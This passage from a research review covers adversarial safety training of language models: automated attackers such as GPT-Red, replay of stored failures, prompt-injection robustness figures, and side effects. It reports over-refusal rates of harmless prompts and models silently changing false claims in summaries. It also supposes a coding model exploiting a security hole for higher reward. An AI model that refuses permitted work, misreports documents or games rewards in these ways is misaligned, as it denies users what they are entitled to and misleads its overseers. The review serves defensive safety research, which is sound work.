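With only one defender, GPT-Red's early versions often settled on a narrow set of strategies. Wallace and colleagues found that using many defenders, each robust to different attacks, encouraged the attacker to look for each one's particular weaknesses. They trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks that had worked on one model against the other eight. Many didn't always transfer, so the attacker had apparently tailored them. This is good evidence of tailoring, but the paper describes the comparison with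 a single defender only as a preliminary finding. TriPlay-RL offers some support, since an attacker trained against several models succeeded more often on all three test models than one trained against a single model.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. The tests differed a lot in how closely they resembled that training:

| Test | Relation to the training attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
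|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | The attacks were GPT-Red's strongest, while training used its weaker ones; coding was absent from this training | Resisted over 50%, and up to 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 contest | Same attacker, separate exercise | Under 4% succeeded |
| Attacks people wrote for that contest | Different attackers, with attacks written for earlier models | None succeeded, after correcting one grading error |
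| One difficult type of direct prompt injection | Attacks generated by GPT-Red | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The held-out coding tasks and the human attacks are the best evidence that the training generalised. But the human attacks were a fixed set that their writers couldn't adjust to GPT-5.6. Most of the other tests used the same attacker that had supplied the training data.

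Comparisons between model versions don't isolate GPT-Red's contribution either. The Hacker News (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections. However, OpenAI had trained every new model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so GPT-5.5 had already been trained on similar attacks. The two models presumably differed in other ways too.

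### Replaying stored failures

As the attacker changes its attacks, the defender may lose its resistance to earlier ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, address this with Safety Self-Play, which also uses one model as both attacker and defender. A language model judge scores each reply from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance with a harmful request. The defender's reward falls from 1 to 0 as the score rises, and the attacker's reward is 1 minus the defender's.

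When the defender's reward is too low, the method stores the prompt and later trains on it again. It also stores the goals on which the attacker failed. The priority of a stored item $i$ is

$$(1 - r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}}$$

where $r_i$ is the latest reward, $n_i$ the number of times the method has replayed the item, and $N$ the number of items in store. The first term favours items on which the model still does badly, and the second favours those it has rarely revisited. With 1,000 stored prompts and $c = 0.5$, a prompt with a reward of 0.25 and eight replays has a priority of about 1.19. One with a reward of 0.5 and no replays has a priority of 1.81, so it comes first.

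Each time a stored prompt is used, the model writes a new reply to it. Reusing only the prompt avoids the problem with repeating reversed steps on stored failures. If the new reply is good enough, the prompt is removed from the store.

Wang and colleagues tested the method against six published attack methods. These are the average percentages of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No defence | Self-play without replay | Replay without the priority rule | Full method |
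|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 68.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Mistral3-8B | 74.9 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.3 | 9.4 | 8.4 | 6.5 |

The paper gives two values for one of Vicuna's results, and using the other value would lower Vicuna's last figure to 5.7. With either value, self-play accounts for most of the improvement. Replay then helped all four models, and for three of them the choice of what to replay mattered more than replay itself.

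The test attacks came from outside the training loop, and the researchers removed the test goals from the training set. But both sets of goals drew partly on HarmBench, so they probably covered similar kinds of harm. The experiment doesn't measure forgetting directly, because it tests the final models on outside attacks rather than on the attacks they had once learned to resist. Replay also adds training examples, which could explain some of the gain.

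Unlike Self-RedTeam, the method trains only on harmful goals and always gives refusals the top score. In a test of over-refusal, the trained models refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts. Four other defences led to more of these refusals, but Wang and colleagues give no figure for the untrained models.

Yu and colleagues point out that one lucky refusal can make a dangerous prompt look solved. If the defender still fails on a prompt 40% of the time, a single new reply will be safe 60% of the time. DACE instead counts the successes $s$ and failures $f$ of each stored attack and estimates its chance of succeeding as

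$$\frac{1 + s}{2 + s + f}$$

The counts shrink a little every round so that old evidence matters less as the defender changes. Under the default settings, an attack stays in the store until it has failed at least twice. In this example, the defender would still give two safe replies in a row 36% of the time, so the rule only reduces the problem.

They also propose measuring forgetting by how much more often an old attack succeeds now than when the attacker first found it. This can miss a relapse. If an attack succeeded 60% of the time at first, 10% after training and 40% later, the measure shows an improvement of 20 points, even though the defender has lost 30 of the 50 points it gained.

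### Does a wider search fix a class of failures?

Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to think it could. Their argument assumes that a refusal always earns a reward of zero and that training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The defender could always refuse, so it must earn at least zero on average. If any prompt drew a reply worth less than zero, the attacker would switch to that prompt and bring the defender's average below zero. So no such prompt can exist, and every reply is safe according to the reward model.

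Real training falls well short of this. The attacker tries only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the equilibrium is difficult in practice. Their jointly trained model still gave harmful replies to 37.2% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. The guarantee also covers only harm that the reward model detects. An attacker rewarded for eliciting harmful replies is not trained to find contradictions, for example, or kinds of harm that the labeller misses.

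The results suggest that the search also protects models against attacks it didn't find. GPT-5.6 became more robust on coding tasks excluded from its prompt injection training, and Self-RedTeam's models became harder to break with methods they had never faced. But the remaining failures can still be easy to find. At a success rate of 4% per attempt, an attacker making 17 independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI's test left out the other safeguards around the model.

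The search misses some failures entirely. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider, and that GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks over several turns, and requests for prohibited content.

A more demanding test would freeze the trained defender and train a new attacker against it, starting from a different model and different seeds. If the new attacker quickly found failures of the old kind, the earlier training would mostly have changed which prompts caused them. If it needed far more attempts than before, the failures would have become much rarer. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6, a document on the model's safety testing, that it used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to look for universal jailbreaks, and that testing continues while the model is in use.

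## What side effects does the training have, and does the result last?

Training against unsafe replies can make a model refuse harmless requests, and later training on ordinary tasks can undo much of the improvement in safety. There is weaker evidence that a model can pick up information from text that its training only penalised, and that safety training can lead it to misreport documents containing false or offensive claims.

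### Why training against harmful answers leads to over-refusal

If every negative example in a dataset is a harmful answer to a harmful request, training never penalises refusals, and the model can respond safely to every harmful request with one stock refusal. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, learning to refuse requests about bombs may also make it refuse questions about gardening.

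An invented model with two adjustable numbers, $b$ and $w$, shows how this happens. Its probability of refusing is $\sigma(b + ws)$, where $s$ is how dangerous the request sounds. A gardening question has an $s$ of 0, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program has 0.5, and a request for bomb-making instructions has 1. At the start, $b$ is −4 and $w$ is 4. Training then continues until the model refuses the bomb request 98.2% of the time. The table shows how often it refuses each request:

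| Training data | Gardening | Killing a program | Making a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| Harmful requests only | 11.9% | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| Harmful requests and gardening questions | 1.8% | 50.0% | 98.2% |
| Harmful requests and questions about killing a program | 0.03% | 11.9% | 98.2% |

Each step on the bomb request raises $b$ and $w$ by the same amount, and $b$ affects every request. Adding gardening questions, with refusals as the negative examples, brings $b$ back down. But $w$ then has to rise further, so the model still refuses half the questions about killing a program. It learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous only when it trains on both, which is why Self-RedTeam's harmless seeds resemble harmful ones. A real model has billions of weights and can make much finer distinctions, but its training data still have to contain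 the cases it should distinguish.

### How much helpfulness does safety cost?

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off on a Llama-3 model in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*. They measured safety by the number of harmless replies to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and helpfulness by the win rate on general instructions. For the last two rows, the model wrote 16, 32 or 64 replies per prompt. The preferred reply was the safe one with the highest reward score, and the rejected reply was the unsafe one with the lowest.

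| DPO training | Harmless replies | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Both, one after the other | 97.5–99.8% | 34.4–46.4% |
| Both together | 99.4–99.6% | 53.0–54.4% |

Training on both kinds of data together left the model no less helpful than the starting model, but about 14 points less helpful than training for helpfulness alone. Drawing more samples made almost no difference to this result. When the model trained on one kind of data after the other, the win rate was 39.6% with 16 samples, 34.4% with 32 and 46.4% with 64, which isn't a steady trend. Even the best of these results was worse than the starting model.

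Huang and colleagues think the prompts limit how helpful a safe reply can be. A plain request for bomb-making instructions has no reply that is both safe and very helpful, so sampling more replies can't produce one. On prompts like this, over 30% of the model's replies got the lowest possible helpfulness score.

They therefore rewrote the prompts by picking safety prompts that drew unhelpful replies and having a language model merge each with a different kind of request. They kept only versions to which the model gave both acceptable and unacceptable replies, and chose the version with the widest gap in score between the two. An invented example is a question about cleaning a bathroom with bleach and ammonia. The best reply warns that the mixture is toxic and suggests a safe method, so a stock refusal is no longer the best answer.

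The researchers replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 of these merged prompts and trained on them together with general helpfulness data. The model gave harmless replies 96.5% of the time and had a helpfulness win rate of 79.1%, compared with 56.2% and 71.1% for ordinary DPO on mixed safety and helpfulness data. The earlier limit therefore came at least partly from the training data.

This remedy improves helpfulness by giving the model a better reply to prefer, and doesn't rely on penalising refusals. The rejected reply is always an unsafe one, even when the aim is to improve helpfulness. Huang and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous, so their results measure general helpfulness rather than over-refusal.

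### Can a model learn from text that training only penalises?

To avoid a particular piece of text, a model may first have to memorise it. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether such memories can resurface. The experiment used Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million weights, and made-up passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from a set of 26. The training had three phases:

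1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO made 2,560 specific passwords less likely than random ones after "regular". Each of them appeared 60 times, and Roger froze the second half of the network during this phase.
3. The model learned to write 95% of those passwords after the word "reverse", while DPO continued to penalise all of them after "regular".

The remaining 128 passwords appeared only as negative examples. If the model had learned nothing about them, it would have given each of their tokens a probability of 1 in 26, or 3.8%, after "reverse". Over eight runs, the average was about 4.3%, a relative increase of 13%. The model had learned to write most of the passwords it had been avoiding, and this apparently generalized slightly to the rest.

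The effect is small. Over 16 tokens, a 13% increase per token multiplies to $1.13^{16} \approx 7$, so a whole password was about seven times as likely as by chance. But chance here is about 1 in 40 billion trillion, so the increase wouldn't help anyone guess the password. These figures come from the moment in the third phase when the effect was strongest. Random passwords measured in the same way stayed slightly below chance, so the choice of moment doesn't explain the result.

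Roger also had to set up the training carefully. The effect disappeared without the two prefixes or the freezing, and it appeared only in some Pythia models, when fewer than a quarter of the penalised passwords were held out. The experiment shows that this kind of learning is possible, but not that ordinary safety training causes it.

Training on a model's own failures should usually carry less risk, because the model could already write the text it is penalised for. Roger similarly says that jailbreaks mostly bring out content a model could produce before its safety training. The risk is greater when a model discovers something new. For example, a coding model might find a security hole by trial and error and exploit it for a higher reward. Penalising the exploit could then store its details in the model's weights, and someone with access to the model's token probabilities might even recover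 them by looking for unusually low ones. The simplest precaution is to remove passwords, personal details and working exploits from negative examples.

### Does safety training make summaries less faithful?

A summary should report what a document claims, even if the claim is false. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models often change false claims without saying so. One document claimed that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o's summary described a study that had refuted this, although the prompt told it to report what the document said.

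The researchers created 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim. Models would normally accept the claim in one document and reject it in the other. The faithfulness gap is the share of faithful summaries for documents whose claims models would normally accept, minus the share for documents whose claims they would normally reject. A summary that reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer counted as faithful.

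To test whether safety training causes the gap, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on Tulu 3, an open collection of post-training data, with and without its safety examples. Each version went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. These are the gaps in percentage points:

| Topic | Fine-tuning, all data | Fine-tuning, no safety data | DPO, all data | DPO, no safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 17.1 | 14.9 | 40.4 | 32.9 |
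| Facts and maths | 10.0 | 10.3 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Subjective questions | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| All | 9.7 | 8.7 | 21.8 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data made summaries on safety topics more faithful, but it lowered the model's average score on safety tests after DPO from 80.1 to 48.4. About four fifths of the faithfulness gap on these topics remained without the safety data, so most of the problem must come from something else, although Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver. The gap after DPO grew on facts and maths.

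The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of negative examples, because it removed good and bad safety examples together. DPO, which trains on rejected replies, more than doubled the overall gap even without safety data, but the two stages also train on different data. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that DPO datasets often mark faithful summaries of false claims as rejected. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of DPO from that of the preferences in its data.

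A further experiment shows that the choice of pairs affects the gap. The researchers repeated only the DPO stage of a Tulu 3 model's training, using 1,119 new pairs in which the preferred summary was faithful and the rejected one was not. The gap was 10.7 points, down from 21.6 for the standard DPO model. The new pairs changed the preferred replies as well as the rejected ones, so a test of the negative examples alone would need to keep the preferred replies the same and train with and without the rejected ones. The researchers also didn't check whether the new model was less safe or less capable.

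The most serious errors may be less common in practice. The researchers also tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation. The models still summarised many posts unfaithfully, mostly by softening the claims. However, they reversed a claim without saying so in only 2 of 4,592 replies.

A training loop could make this problem worse if its labeller judged replies without taking the task into account. The labeller would then flag an accurate summary of an offensive document as offensive, and training would make such summaries less likely.

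### Does the safety survive further training?

Developers often train a model further after its safety training, for example on a customer's data. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the safety lasts. They used DPO to train three models on pairs chosen from 50 of each model's own replies per prompt, and trained other copies on existing preference pairs. They then trained all the models on harmless instructions, using the ordinary loss. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests that drew a harmful reply:

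| Model | Training pairs | After DPO | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Existing | 0.06 | 75.40 |
| Mistral-7B | Own replies | 0.19 | 71.28 |
| Alpaca-7B | Existing | 66.32 | 86.79 |
| Alpaca-7B | Own replies | 58.05 | 84.35 |
| Vicuna-7B | Existing | 7.56 | 48.53 |
| Vicuna-7B | Own replies | 3.53 | 45.83 |

Models trained on their own replies ended up 2 to 4 points safer than those trained on the existing pairs, but Mistral still lost most of its safety and Vicuna lost much of it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method helps models retain safety, but only Mistral lost less safety with it than with the existing pairs. For Alpaca and Vicuna, the harmful rate rose slightly more after training on their own replies, and they ended up safer only because they were safer to begin with.

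The two methods also used different data. Skipping prompts without a safe reply removed 34% of the prompts for Alpaca and about 11.5% for the other models, so the models trained on their own replies missed some of the hardest requests.

A near-perfect safety score straight after training was a poor guide to how long the safety would last. Among the models trained on their own replies, Mistral gave a harmful answer to about 1 in 500 requests before the further training and Vicuna to about 1 in 28, but afterwards Mistral was much less safe than Vicuna.

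Zhang and colleagues think safety is easy to lose partly because models learn refusals as stock phrases. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's sampled replies to harmful requests began with the same few words, while the most common opening for ordinary requests appeared in only about 1% of replies. In another experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 steps.

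To test this explanation, they trained one version of the Llama-3-8B base model on stock refusals and another on safe replies that explained what was wrong with each request, both with the ordinary loss. After safety training, the harmful rate was 41.9% for stock refusals and 35.1% for explanations. After further training on harmless instructions, the rates rose to 79.8% and 60.6%. The gap grew from about 7 points to 19, which is clearer evidence that explanations help the safety training last. But another model wrote the explanations, and the training used no negative examples, so the result supports using better positive examples rather than training on a model's own failures.

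Even training on maths can make a model less safe. After three passes over about 7,500 school maths problems, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 60.6% to 16.2% for the model trained on stock refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% for the one trained on explanations. Zhang and colleagues also note that mixing safety examples into later training, a common precaution, doesn't reliably prevent this decline.

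### What should an evaluation test?

The labeller in the final test should not be the one used in training, as it was in the CRINGE safety test. A second labeller that measures something different is also useful. Zhang and colleagues scored the same replies from their Llama-3-8B models with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and with StrongREJECT, whose harm score is

$$\frac{(1-f)(c+s-2)}{8}$$

Here $f$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ and $s$ rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and specific the reply is. A refusal therefore scores 0, and a fully convincing and specific answer scores 1. Lower is better for both measures:

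| Safety training | Unsafe according to Llama Guard | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 0.261 |
| Stock refusals | 44.6% | 0.290 |
| Explanations | 35.6% | 0.230 |

Training with stock refusals halved the share of replies that Llama Guard classified as unsafe, but slightly raised the model's harmfulness score on StrongREJECT. One possible reason is that the model without safety training wrote many unsafe replies that were too vague or confused to be useful. Using only one of these scores could easily mislead a developer.

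The test prompts should be new, include kinds of attack that the training didn't cover, and be numerous enough to catch rare failures. If a model gives no harmful replies to $n$ independent prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For AdvBench's 520 prompts, that is nearly 0.6%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

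The test also needs harmless prompts, including some that sound dangerous. XSTest has 250 of these, and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison. Zhang and colleagues' model trained on stock refusals refused 9.2% of the harmless prompts and 76.0% of the unsafe ones. The model trained on explanations refused 9.6% and 75.5%. The difference on the harmless prompts is one prompt, so the advantage of training on explanations doesn't seem to come from refusing more often.

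Tests of general ability should cover several skills, because Chen and colleagues' models mostly kept their general knowledge but got worse at following precise instructions. The tests should also ask the model to summarize documents that contain false or offensive claims. Zahraei and colleagues point out that existing faithfulness benchmarks use harmless sources, so they would miss the errors described above.

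Developers should repeat all these tests after further training on at least two kinds of task. They should give the same further training to a copy of the model that never had the safety training. Zhang and colleagues' DPO comparison has no such copy, so it can't show whether the safety training lowered Mistral's final harmful rate of 71%. A third copy, trained only on the positive examples, would show how much the negative examples contributed.
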